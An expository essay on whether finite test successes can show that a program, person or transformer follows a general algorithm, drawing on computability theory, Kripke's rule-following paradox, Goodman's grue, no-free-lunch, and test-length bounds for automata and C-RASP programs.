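# Verifying General Algorithms from Finite Successes

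## What verifying a general algorithm means

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for answering questions of one kind, such as what two numbers add up to or which route between two towns is shortest. A general algorithm is a finite procedure that gives the right answer to every question of its kind, however many there are. Verifying that a system follows one is hard because a tester can ask it only finitely many questions, and the system can answer all of those correctly using memorised answers or narrow methods that happen to cover them. Programmers face this problem when they test software, psychologists when they infer from behaviour how a person calculates, and philosophers of language when they ask how speakers with finite abilities can understand an unlimited number of sentences.

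### Three programs that add

Suppose that three programs each take two whole numbers and return a whole number. The carrying program adds the digits column by column from the right, carrying one to the next column whenever a total is ten or more. The table program stores the sum for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, a million pairs, and looks up the answer. If either number is larger than 999, it stops without an answer. The guessing program uses the same table, but for a pair outside the table it returns the larger of the two numbers, which is right for 5,000 + 0 and wrong for 5,000 + 3.

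A tester now gives each program the same 1,000 sums, all on numbers below 1,000. Each program gets all 1,000 right.

Someone might claim any of three things from such a record. The weakest is test success, which means the system answered every test question correctly. Full correctness means it answers every question in the domain correctly, where the domain is the set of inputs the claim covers. Generality means its answers are right because it follows one general procedure. Generality implies full correctness, and full correctness implies test success as long as the tests come from the domain. Which of these claims are true of the three programs depends on which inputs the domain includes.

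| Program | The 1,000 test sums | All pairs below 1,000 | All pairs of whole numbers | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | all right | all right | all right | one procedure for every pair |
| Table | all right | all right | no answer outside the table | a stored answer for each pair |
| Guessing | all right | all right | outside the table, right only when one number is 0 | stored answers, then a guess |

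If the domain is the million pairs below 1,000, all three programs are fully correct, but two of them are correct because they use a list. A program can therefore be fully correct without being general. On a finite domain, a complete and accurate table is as correct as any program can be. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, makes the same point about yes-or-no questions. For any finite set of numbers, some program decides which numbers belong to it, because the program can contain the list.

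The choice of domain is thus part of the claim. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) define an algorithm for a function as a procedure whose output matches the function on every input in the domain. They criticize psychologists who explain a mental ability by a heuristic and defend it by pointing out that it got every tested input right. A heuristic, in their sense, is a shortcut that goes wrong on at least one input, so if it got every tested input right, its errors are on untested ones. Restricting the domain to the inputs that matter in practice changes the function, and a defender who does this must justify choosing exactly those inputs.

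A finite program cannot store a separate answer to every question in an unlimited domain, so a fully correct program must contain something besides a table, though it may contain a table too. Van Rooij and colleagues borrow a construction from the computer scientist Uwe Schöning for correcting a procedure that errs on finitely many inputs. The program lists those inputs with their right answers and consults the list before running the procedure, which makes it correct on every input. Similarly, a fourth adding program could look up every pair below 1,000 and carry digits for the rest. It would contain a general procedure and be correct on all whole numbers, yet all of its 1,000 test answers would come from the table. A claim of generality can be about what a system contains or about what produced its recorded answers, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the other.

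### Functions, programs and algorithms

A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with one output, however one finds the output. Addition pairs (2, 3) with 5, whether the 5 comes from carrying, from a table or from counting on fingers. A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine can run. Many programs compute the same function. Bédard notes that even the function that adds one to a number appears infinitely often in an ordered list of all possible programs. A programmer can always insert another instruction that doesn't change the result.

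The standard exact model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. In Bédard's version, it has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or a blank, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a control that is always in one of finitely many states. The current state and scanned symbol determine which rule from a finite list applies. Following that rule, the machine writes a symbol or moves one cell left or right, then enters a state, which may be the same one. It halts when no rule applies. A function is computable if some Turing machine, started on any input for which the function has a value, halts with that value on its tape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, ordinary computers can compute only a tiny subset of all functions, which does not include the function that determines, for every program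 and input, whether the program ever halts.

An algorithm is more abstract than a program text and less abstract than a function. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) illustrates this with merge sort and quicksort, two ways of putting a list in order. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, whereas quicksort picks one item and separates the smaller items from the larger. Programmers have written many programs for each, and every correct program for either computes the same function.

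Nobody has a sharp test for when two programs express the same algorithm, and Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that none exists. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly divides the larger number by the smaller and replaces the larger with the remainder. Another version, closer to what Euclid wrote, repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. For 48 and 18, the first version takes three divisions, the second takes four subtractions, and both give 6. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears. Carrying and looking up differ much more than Euclid's two versions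 do, but a claim that a system uses a particular general algorithm is still a little vague for the same reason.

### Real machines and ideal ones

Every physical machine has limited memory and eventually breaks, unlike a Turing machine, which has an endless tape and never wears out. So no physical machine can add every pair of whole numbers. When we call a pocket calculator an adder, we are describing an idealised version of it.

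*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs a 1984 lecture in which the philosopher Saul Kripke examined this idealisation. A mechanical adder carries one by turning a gear and an electronic adder by sending a pulse, and the description "carries one" fits both because it leaves out the hardware. Limited storage is less of an obstacle to adding than to multiplying. A device that adds two numbers digit by digit from the right has to remember only whether there is a one to carry, while multiplication needs a store that grows with the numbers. Devices that perform either operation can break down. Kripke's central observation is that calling a calculator's wrong sum a malfunction makes sense only relative to a program that the machine ought to be running. The designers' intentions supply that program for a calculator, but no stated intentions are available for a brain or for a device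 that fell from the sky.

Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, argues that the problem is circular, because we have to idealise a machine's behaviour to know which function it computes, but we already have to know the function to idealise the behaviour. People are finite in the same way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke held that all of a speaker's dispositions to answer addition questions are finite, not just the answers the speaker has given. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the standard account of physical computing can meet such criticisms without circularity. Whoever is right, saying that a physical system adds means that it would give the right sums if it had enough storage and didn't break down, which assumes some view of what counts as a breakdown.

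### What a judge has to go on

A judge who sees only inputs and outputs faces a black box. *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, describes a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There were 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs of factors, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years, so only a sample could be tested. One wrong answer in a sample refutes full correctness, while a run of right answers gives it inductive support, how much depending on what else the judge assumes about the box. Dijkstra wanted more than inductive support, and concluded that a convincing demonstration has to take the structure of the mechanism into account.

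A reader can see that structure in the code. As Bédard remarks, a Turing machine's list of rules encodes all there is to know about it. Someone who reads the code can tell the carrying program from the table program without running either, and can draw conclusions about untried inputs. Those conclusions have deductive support to the extent that the reader can work out what follows from the code.

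Some systems have no text to read, or none that an outsider can follow, but a judge can open them and study the gears, circuits or nerve cells for causal evidence about what produces the answers. The philosopher Gareth Evans devised a toy language that shows what such evidence could decide, and *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) works through it. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 possible sentences. One theory of the language lists a meaning for each of the 100 sentences. A compositional theory gives a meaning to each of the twenty words and adds one rule for combining them. The two theories agree on every sentence, much as the carrying program and the table program agree on every pair below 1,000.

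Evans held that the two theories still differ about what goes on inside a speaker. The list requires 100 separate inner states, while the compositional theory requires twenty, one for each word. Each sentence uses two of these twenty states, and each state is used in ten sentences. Injury or forgetting could therefore show which theory fits a speaker. Someone who lost one of the twenty states would lose ten sentences together, while someone with a list might lose only one. Heal (1994) reports a later version from the philosopher Martin Davies, in which a person tacitly knows a theory if there is evidence of a separate causal element inside the person for each of the theory's propositions.

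A system's history is also evidence. Evans considered how speakers learn a language as well as how they lose it. If they understand a new sentence after meeting its words in other sentences, that supports the twenty states. In the adding case, somebody would have had to put a million sums into the table, and the designer's notes or a learner's exercise book may show whether anyone did. Such records support a conclusion about generality by making some explanations of the successes more plausible than others. Wright ranks evidence from learning and loss ahead of neurophysiology because it would guide the choice of a neurophysiological theory. Wright also doubts that this evidence favours a compositional theory of meaning over the plain list combined with a statement of what causes what. That doubt concerns the form a theory of meaning should take, so it does not affect the difference between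 100 causes and twenty.

A proof can establish full correctness for every input at once, even when the number of inputs is unlimited. Dijkstra gives one for a short program that finds the remainder when a whole number *a* is divided by a positive whole number *d*. The program doubles *d* until the result exceeds *a*, then repeatedly halves that result until it is back at *d*. After each halving, it subtracts the current value from what is left of *a*, unless the current value is larger. For 29 and 4, the doubling gives 8, 16 and 32. The program then subtracts 16, 8 and 4 in turn, which leaves 1. The proof shows that after every round of halving and subtraction, what is left is non-negative, smaller than the current value, and differs from *a* by a multiple of *d*. When the current value is back at *d*, what is left must therefore be the remainder, for any such *a* and *d*.

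A correctness proof does depend on the machine. Critics objected to Dijkstra that real computers lack perfect arithmetic, and he answered that a proof should state which properties of the machine it relies on. This one requires exact whole-number arithmetic between 0 and 2*a*. Proving a program fully correct also doesn't prove that it is general, at least on a finite domain. For example, the table program could be proved correct for numbers below 1,000 by checking its million entries one by one.

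## Why finite successes never single out one rule

A finite record of right answers always fits more than one rule. Suppose that a computable function *f* maps each whole-number question to its right answer, also a whole number, and that a system has answered finitely many of these questions correctly. Let *m* be any question that the tester did not ask. For each positive whole number *k*, let *g*<sub>*k*</sub> be the function that agrees with *f* everywhere except at *m*, where its value is *f*(*m*) + *k*. A program for *g*<sub>*k*</sub> can check whether the input is *m*, print the stored number *f*(*m*) + *k* if it is, and otherwise run the program for *f*. Every *g*<sub>*k*</sub> is therefore computable and matches the record, but is wrong at *m*.

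A rival program can pass every test and still be wrong on all but finitely many inputs. For example, it could match *f* up to the largest tested number and add 1 to every answer after that. Even when the only possible answers are yes and no, there are infinitely many rivals if the domain is unlimited, because a program could give the wrong answer to any of the infinitely many untested questions.

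### Regions of a circle

A well-known puzzle shows how natural the wrong rule can look. Drawing a straight line, or chord, between every pair of points marked on a circle divides the circle into regions. If no three chords cross at the same spot inside, one, two, three, four and five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Most people asked to continue this sequence double the last number and say 32, but six points give 31 regions.

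Drawing the chords one at a time shows why. Each new chord adds one region, plus one more for every earlier chord it crosses inside the circle, so the total is 1 plus the number of chords plus the number of crossings. Every pair of points gives one chord and every set of four points gives exactly one crossing. The number of regions is therefore 1 + C(*n*,2) + C(*n*,4), where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*.

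| Points | Chords | Crossings | Regions | Doubling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 57 | 64 |

In Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it, the doubling rule gives the sum of a whole row, and the circle formula gives the sum of its first five numbers. The two rules agree on the first five rows because none of those rows has more than five numbers. The sixth row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, so the circle formula leaves out the last 1.

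These are not the only two candidates, because we can add *k* × C(*n*−1,5) to the circle formula for any whole number *k*. The extra term is zero for up to five points and equals *k* for six, so the sixth number can be any whole number. With *k* = 69 it is 100. With *k* = 1 it is 32, which matches the doubling rule, but the seventh number is then 63 instead of 64. A longer list of numbers would eliminate some of these rules but leave infinitely many others. The argument about chords and crossings, which doesn't depend on the list, proves the formula for the circle.

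### Hume, Goodman and Kripke

David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), divides the objects of human reason into relations of ideas and matters of fact. We can discover relations of ideas, such as that three times five equals half of thirty or that 68 + 57 = 125, by thought alone, whatever exists in the world. What a machine will print when someone next enters 68 + 57 is a matter of fact, because we can suppose without contradiction that it will print something other than 125. Hume's problem of induction is how to justify beliefs about matters of fact that nobody has observed yet. Such beliefs assume that the unobserved will resemble the observed. Deduction can't prove this assumption, since its denial is consistent, and anyone who argues for it from its past success is already assuming it.

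A reconstruction of the problem in the journal Glass Bead presents a choice between two kinds of inference. Deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises but adds no content, so 1,000 right answers imply nothing about the next one. An inference that does add content can't guarantee its conclusion. According to the same account, replacing certainty with probability only raises the question of why a past frequency should continue.

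Hume's problem arises even if everyone agrees about which pattern the observations show. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman used the invented word "grue" to show that the same observations can fit conflicting patterns. A thing is grue if someone examines it before time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Before *t*, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. Someone who projects "green" expects emeralds first examined after *t* to be green, while someone who projects "grue" expects them to be blue. Neither prediction requires any emerald to change colour.

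Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced "bleen", which swaps the two colours. A speaker brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, and could make the same complaint about our word. The advice to "expect more of the same" is therefore empty until we know what counts as the same. Goodman favoured "green" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions and have not used "grue". The example also shows testers that time can be a hidden input. A program that adds until the end of 2030 and subtracts afterwards could pass a test of every pair of numbers below 1,000 this year.

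Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) concerns what a person means now rather than what will happen next. Kripke takes the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings but does not claim that Wittgenstein would accept this version of it. In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus, which gives the sum of two numbers if both are less than 57 and otherwise gives 5. If the sceptic is right, the answer that fits the person's past use of "plus" is 5. The number 57 is only an example, because, as Jackman points out in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, there must be some number larger than any the person has added.

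*A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* (Guardo, 2023) quotes passages in which Kripke distinguishes two senses in which 125 is correct. First, 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, regardless of what anyone means by their words. Second, it is the answer that fits what the person meant by "plus". The sceptic challenges only the second sense.

Hume and Goodman ask what we may believe on limited evidence. Kripke's sceptic goes further and asks what fact makes it true that the person meant plus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sceptic grants perfect recall and accurate calculation, and allows appeal to facts of any kind, including mental ones. If no such fact exists, better evidence won't help, because there is nothing for it to reveal. Philosophers disagree about how much of the argument concerns knowledge. On Hannah Ginsborg's reading, the argument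 needs a claim about knowledge, while *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* defends the standard view that such claims are only a dramatic device.

The person's method is an obvious candidate for the missing fact. One reply in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* is that the person has always added in columns and carried. Kripke considers a similar reply about counting, in which a person adds by pushing two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. The sceptic then suggests that by "count" the person always meant "quount", which differs from counting for large heaps. The sceptic can reinterpret any further instruction that explains "count" in the same way.

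Guardo argues that the sceptic's doubt applies to familiar sums as much as to new ones. Suppose the person has met 68 + 57 many times and always answered 125. The sceptic asked what the person meant, and this behaviour doesn't settle that, because the earlier answers could all have been mistakes.

A tester who has already chosen addition as the standard can judge full correctness without answering Kripke's question. But the question does affect claims of generality, because they depend on which procedure the system follows.

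### What a person would answer

Many philosophers have looked for the missing fact in dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would shatter if someone did. Similarly, a person might mean addition by "plus" because they would answer any "plus" question with the sum. On this account, someone who would say 125 when asked for 68 + 57 means plus rather than the original quus, even if nobody has ever asked them.

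Kripke replied that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, so nobody is disposed to give their sum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name skaddition for a function that gives the sum when the numbers are small enough that the person is disposed to add them, and 5 otherwise. Every answer the person would ever give fits both addition and skaddition.

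Kripke thought that we can't appeal to what the person would say with a longer life and a larger brain, because nobody can tell what that would be. The extra brain matter might drive the person mad or lead to quus-like answers. If we specify that the enlarged person carries out the original intention to add, we assume what dispositions were supposed to explain.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Simon Blackburn argues in defence that ordinary dispositions are unlimited in a harmless way. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri with exactly the same physical make-up, whereas a person who added the longest numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain the person might also beat Magnus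 Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't give anyone the potential to be world champion now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains that the objection is that these extended dispositions don't exist, not that we don't know what they are.

*Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism* (Podlaskowski, 2012) discusses another defence, the view that dispositions to complete simple tasks fix what a speaker means. The view is appealing for column addition, where there are 100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carried one, so 200 small dispositions cover every column of every sum. But the person must also be disposed to repeat the step until no columns are left, and that disposition fails after some number of columns. The rule "repeat, but stop after a trillion columns" would fit the person just as well. Blackburn also appeals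 to repeating procedures a person is disposed to use, but critics answer that using a procedure already means following a rule.

Kripke also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose someone always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that this person means addition and gets it wrong. But if people mean whatever function matches the answers they are disposed to give, this person means a strange function that gives 28 for 19 and 19, and the answer is right.

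Jared Warren tries to allow for mistakes by restricting the conditions under which a person's answers count. He proposes that a person means addition if, when clear-headed and free from interference, they are stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases. The disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as the questions accumulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main article objects that someone who means a quus-like function, and reliably gets it wrong by answering with the sum, has the same disposition. Excluding that person would require a description of the conditions that includes what the person means.

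According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke thought that almost all objections to the dispositional account come down to the difference between what people would answer and what they should answer. Someone who means addition should answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, even if tiredness or a slip would lead them to another answer, but their dispositions determine only what they would answer.

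Guardo argues that if our dispositions make no reference to when a question is asked, they have too little structure to answer the sceptic, and if they do, the dispositional account begs the question.

These objections count against dispositions as a complete account of meaning, but not against more modest claims. For example, the claim that a calculator would give the right sum for every pair of eight-digit numbers is about a finite set of dispositions that the device can have. It doesn't involve the unreachable numbers that the sceptic relies on.

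### Natural rules and simple rules

David Lewis agreed with the naive answer to Kripke that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and quadding means doing something different. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) supports this with the idea that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that share them really are alike. Green is more natural than grue, and adding is more natural than quadding, whose definition needs an extra "or". When a person's use of a word fits several meanings equally well, the word has the most natural of those meanings.

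Naturalness helps to explain laws of nature when it is applied to physical properties, but Boghossian doubts that the same notion can also cover mathematical functions. Other critics object that speakers know what they mean without working it out. A person who answers 125 doesn't first compare plus with quus and conclude that plus is more natural. If an objective ranking of properties fixed what people mean, it would also be hard to see why we normally trust them when they tell us what they mean. These last two objections have little force for someone judging a black box from outside, but Boghossian's doubt still applies, since that judge has to infer the rule and can't rely on the box's own report of it.

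A similar reply is to choose the simplest rule. Kripke rejected it because simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what someone means only if there is already a fact for them to be right or wrong about. A tester who wants to predict outputs doesn't face this objection, because there is a fact about what the box will print next. The tester's problem is that simple rules can be false. Doubling, for example, is simpler than 1 + C(*n*,2) + C(*n*,4), but it gives the wrong number of regions.

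Simplicity also depends on the language used to state the rules, as Goodman's speakers of "grue" illustrate. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction measures simplicity by the length of computer programs and gives shorter ones more weight. The Glass Bead article objects that a principle of simplicity gets its meaning from the context in which people use it, and becomes arbitrary when turned into a general formula. Program length does depend on the choice of programming language, and a language with a built-in instruction for quus would make quus the shorter program.

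### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning, usually credited to David Wolpert's work in the 1990s, gives the problem an exact form. Suppose there are *N* possible questions, each with *k* possible answers, so that *k<sup>N</sup>* functions map questions to answers. A learner is any rule that takes the right answers to *m* of the questions, where *m* is less than *N*, and predicts an answer to each of the others. In one version of the theorem, every learner gets exactly 1/*k* of the remaining questions right on average over all *k<sup>N</sup>* functions, weighted equally, whichever *m* questions it is given the answers to.

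The proof is by counting. Once *m* answers are known, *k<sup>N−m</sup>* functions still fit them, and these functions are split equally among the *k* possible answers to any unseen question. The learner has seen the same *m* answers whichever function is the true one, so its prediction is right for one function in *k*. For example, with four yes-or-no questions and three known answers, two functions remain, and they disagree about the fourth question. Averaged over the remaining functions, a learner that expects the pattern to continue does no better than one that expects it to break.

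The same count applies to a box under test. Of all the functions that pass the *m* tests, exactly one in *k* gives the right answer to any given untested question, which is the same share as with no tests at all.

All of this depends on giving every function the same weight, which amounts to supposing that someone filled in the answers by rolling a fair *k*-sided die separately for each question. One answer then carries no information about another, so nobody can learn from a sample. Almost all functions produced this way are patternless. If the answers are yes and no, a full table takes *N* bits, and fewer than one function in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than its table, because there are too few short programs. People design machines and train animals, and neither process resembles rolling a die for every answer. Nobody can extend the equal weights to all computable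 functions on an unlimited domain, either, because those functions form an endless list, and no probability distribution gives every item on an endless list the same weight.

Testing can still be useful, but the theorem shows that a sample is evidence about untested questions only if we have some reason, from outside the theorem, to favour certain functions over others.

### What one wrong answer refutes

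One wrong answer shows that a system is not fully correct, but no number of right answers can prove full correctness in an unlimited domain. Generality is harder to refute, because a system can have a general procedure and fail to follow it. People who know how to add sometimes forget to carry, miscopy a digit or lose their place. The usual terms for this difference, competence and performance, come from the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is what speakers know of their language, and performance is what they do with it, subject to limited memory, distraction and slips. For addition, competence is having the procedure, and performance is the answers a person or system gives.

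Kripke's Wittgenstein lets us say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours often enough and their wrong answers still seem to come from our procedure. If someone answers 115 to 68 + 57, it looks like a dropped carry, but an answer of 5 doesn't look like a slip in any method we know. Slips should also be scattered across a person's answers, become more common when the sums are longer or the person is tired, and often disappear when the person checks the work. Someone who drops every carry, answering 28 to 19 + 19 even when rested and careful, probably has a different procedure.

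Anyone who uses this distinction to defend a claim of generality should say in advance what counts as interference. Otherwise every wrong answer can be dismissed as a slip, and no result could count against the claim. When the guessing program from the previous section answered 5,000 to 5,000 + 3, that was not a slip, because the program had enough memory, nothing disturbed it, and it will give the same answer every time. Its right answers below 1,000 are also misleading, because they are flawless performance without any competence at addition.

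## When a finite test does settle the matter

A finite test can prove full correctness if the tester already knows enough about which functions the system might compute. The rival functions in the previous section could pass every test because nothing limited which functions were possible. If the tester can rule out enough of them beforehand, there may be a finite set of questions on which every remaining wrong function gives at least one wrong answer. A system that answers all of those questions correctly must then compute the right function.

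### Polynomials

A polynomial in *x* is a sum of powers of *x*, each multiplied by a fixed number called a coefficient, and its degree is the highest power in it. The values at any *d* + 1 different inputs determine a polynomial of degree at most *d*. If two such polynomials agree at *d* + 1 inputs, their difference also has degree at most *d* and equals zero at those inputs. Only the polynomial that is zero everywhere has degree at most *d* and more than *d* zeros, so the two polynomials are the same.

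In the circle puzzle, the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 fit infinitely many rules, but only one polynomial of degree at most four, which is 1 + C(*n*,2) + C(*n*,4). Restricting the rule to such polynomials excludes doubling, which is not a polynomial, and the extra term *k* × C(*n*−1,5), which has degree five. Someone who knew that the restriction held could have predicted 31 regions without drawing a sixth point.

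If all the coefficients are non-negative whole numbers, two questions are enough to identify a polynomial of any degree. Suppose a box computes 2*x*² + 3. The tester asks for the value at 1, which is the sum of the coefficients, and gets 5. No coefficient can be larger than 5, so the tester next asks for the value at 6 and gets 75. In base 6, 75 is 203, because 75 = 2 × 36 + 0 × 6 + 3. The digits 2, 0 and 3 are the coefficients. This always works because every coefficient is smaller than the base, and a number has only one representation in a given base.

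The tester has to choose the second question after seeing the first answer. The polynomials *x*² + 6 and 7*x* both give 7 at 1 and 42 at 6, so a tester who had chosen 1 and 6 in advance could not tell them apart. A tester who saw the 7 would instead ask for the value at 8, which is 70 for the first polynomial and 56 for the second. No finite list of inputs chosen in advance works for every polynomial of this kind. The product of (*x* − *a*) over every input *a* on the list is zero at each of those inputs, so its positive terms and its negative terms with their signs flipped form two polynomials that agree on the whole list.

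If the restriction is false, the test can mislead. The polynomial 3*x*² − 7*x* + 9 also gives 5 at 1 and 75 at 6, but it gives 7 at 2, where 2*x*² + 3 gives 11. A tester who wrongly believed that no coefficient was negative would identify the box as 2*x*² + 3 and could not detect the mistake from the two answers.

### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It reads a string of symbols from left to right, and its current state and the next symbol determine which state it enters. It accepts the string if it ends in one of its accepting states and rejects it otherwise. For example, an automaton with two states can tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Strings can have any length, but a finite test can still be conclusive if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states.

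If two automata with at most *n* states each agree on every string up to length 2*n* − 2, they agree on all strings. The proof sorts the states of both automata, at most 2*n* in total, into groups. It begins with two groups, the accepting states and the rest. Round *k* then splits any group whose members give different answers on some string of *k* symbols. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will, because each round depends only on the groups from the round before. Each round that splits a group adds at least one more, and there can be at most 2*n* groups, so at most 2*n* − 2 rounds split anything. Automata that agree on every string up to that length have their starting states in the same group after those rounds, so they also agree on every longer string.

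For two-state automata the limit is 2, and it can't be lower. One such automaton accepts every string except the empty one, and another accepts exactly the strings of odd length. They agree on all strings of length 0 and 1 and disagree on all strings of length 2.

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, prove that the same length is enough for a learner who sees only the right answers and must work out the automaton. Each state can be reached by a string of at most *n* − 1 symbols, and any two states can be told apart by a continuation of at most *n* − 2 symbols. So if two short strings give the same answers with every such continuation, the learner can treat them as leading to the same state. To find which state comes next, the learner adds one symbol to a string. The longest string this requires has (*n* − 1) + 1 + (*n* − 2) = 2*n* − 2 symbols.

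There are 2<sup>2*n*−1</sup> − 1 binary strings up to that length.

| Maximum number of states | Longest string | Number of strings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 511 |
| 10 | 18 | 524,287 |
| 100 | 198 | about 8 × 10<sup>59</sup> |

At a billion strings per second, the test for 10 states would take about half a millisecond, and the test for 100 states would take more than 10<sup>43</sup> years.

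T. S. Chow showed in 1978 that a tester needs far fewer strings when there is a correct automaton to compare the box with. Suppose the smallest correct automaton has *n* states and the box has at most *n*. The tester picks one string leading to each state of the correct automaton, and at most *n* − 1 continuations that together distinguish every pair of states. If the box answers correctly on each string followed by each continuation, the *n* strings must lead it to *n* different states, which are all the states it has. The tester then adds each possible symbol to each string and tries the continuations again, which shows where every transition leads. For 100 states, fewer than 20,000 binary strings are enough.

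Every digital machine with a fixed memory is a finite automaton whose states are the possible contents of that memory. A conclusive finite test therefore exists for any such machine, but it is usually far too long to run. One kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible contents, or about 10<sup>2466</sup>.

### When a program can calculate the test length

Chen and colleagues also ask which other classes of functions have a limit like 2*n* − 2. They consider functions that map each binary string to yes or no and have a finite description, such as an automaton's list of transitions. A program can turn any description into a procedure that always halts with an answer. Each description has a complexity, for example its length, and only finitely many descriptions have complexity *c* or less. The length complexity at *c* is the smallest length *N* such that any two different functions of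 complexity at most *c* differ on some string of *N* symbols or fewer.

This number always exists. Any two different functions disagree on some string, and there are only finitely many pairs, so we can find the shortest string that separates each pair and take the length of the longest one as *N*. A learner who sees every string up to length *N* can succeed by choosing the least complex description that fits. If the learner sees only shorter strings, two different functions will sometimes fit all the answers, so it can't always succeed.

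To know when to stop, though, a tester needs this number or a larger one. A bound is computable if some program can calculate it in advance, in this case from *c*. Chen and colleagues prove that a class has a computable bound exactly when its equivalence problem is decidable, which means that some program can take any two descriptions and determine whether they describe the same function.

One direction starts from a program that calculates the bound. Given two descriptions, we take the larger of their complexities, calculate the bound for it, and run both procedures on every string up to that length. The procedures compute the same function exactly when they agree on all of these strings, because the bound guarantees that any difference would appear on at least one of them.

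For the other direction, suppose we have a program that decides equivalence. We can use it to compute the length complexity. We list all the descriptions of complexity at most *c* and run the program on every pair. For each pair that is not equivalent, we try strings in order of length until the two answers differ. This search ends because the pair is known to differ on some string. The greatest length at which any search ends is the length complexity. Without the equivalence program, a search on two descriptions of the same function would never end, and we couldn't distinguish it from a search that only needed more time.

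Context-free grammars have no computable bound. A context-free grammar is a finite list of rules for replacing symbols, and it describes the strings those rules can generate. For example, the two rules "replace S with 0S1" and "delete S" generate 01, 0011, 000111 and every other string of 0s followed by equally many 1s. A standard method can check whether a grammar generates a given string, in time proportional to the cube of the string's length. But no program can decide whether two grammars generate the same strings, because questions about arbitrary programs can be translated into questions about grammars. This holds even for linear grammars, whose rules, like the two above, each insert at most one replaceable symbol.

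A sufficient test length still exists for grammars of any given size. By the theorem, however, no program can calculate one for every size, so any computable formula will give too short a length for infinitely many sizes.

### Length generalisation in transformers

Chen and colleagues wanted to explain length generalisation, which means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training or testing. Their main results concern transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which models trained to add 15-digit numbers failed at 20 digits, whether they had 50 million parameters or 3 billion. Models trained on 30-digit numbers did succeed at 60 digits, but beyond a certain amount of data, more examples made little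 difference.

The theory replaces the network with a program in C-RASP, a small programming language that closely matches what transformers can compute. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program counts how many positions so far meet certain conditions, then compares the counts. A one-layer program counts symbols, so it can tell whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s. A two-layer program can also count the positions at which a first-layer comparison was true.

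The one-layer programs that Chen and colleagues study answer yes when *ak* − *bn* − *d* > 0, where *k* is the number of 1s in a string of length *n*. The coefficients *a*, *b* and *d* are whole numbers between −*T* and *T*, with *a* positive. For each length, a program answers yes when the number of 1s exceeds a threshold. If two programs have different ratios *b*/*a*, their thresholds move apart as the strings get longer. By a length of about 3*T*², the thresholds are more than 1 apart, so the two programs normally disagree on some number of 1s. In the two-layer programs, the first layer makes *K* comparisons, each checking whether the share of 1s so far exceeds a certain fraction. The second layer takes a weighted count of how often each comparison was true.

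| Class | Measure of size | Sufficient test length |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | *n* states | 2*n* − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | length of the grammar | no computable bound |
| Restricted one-layer C-RASP | largest coefficient *T* | proportional to *T*² |
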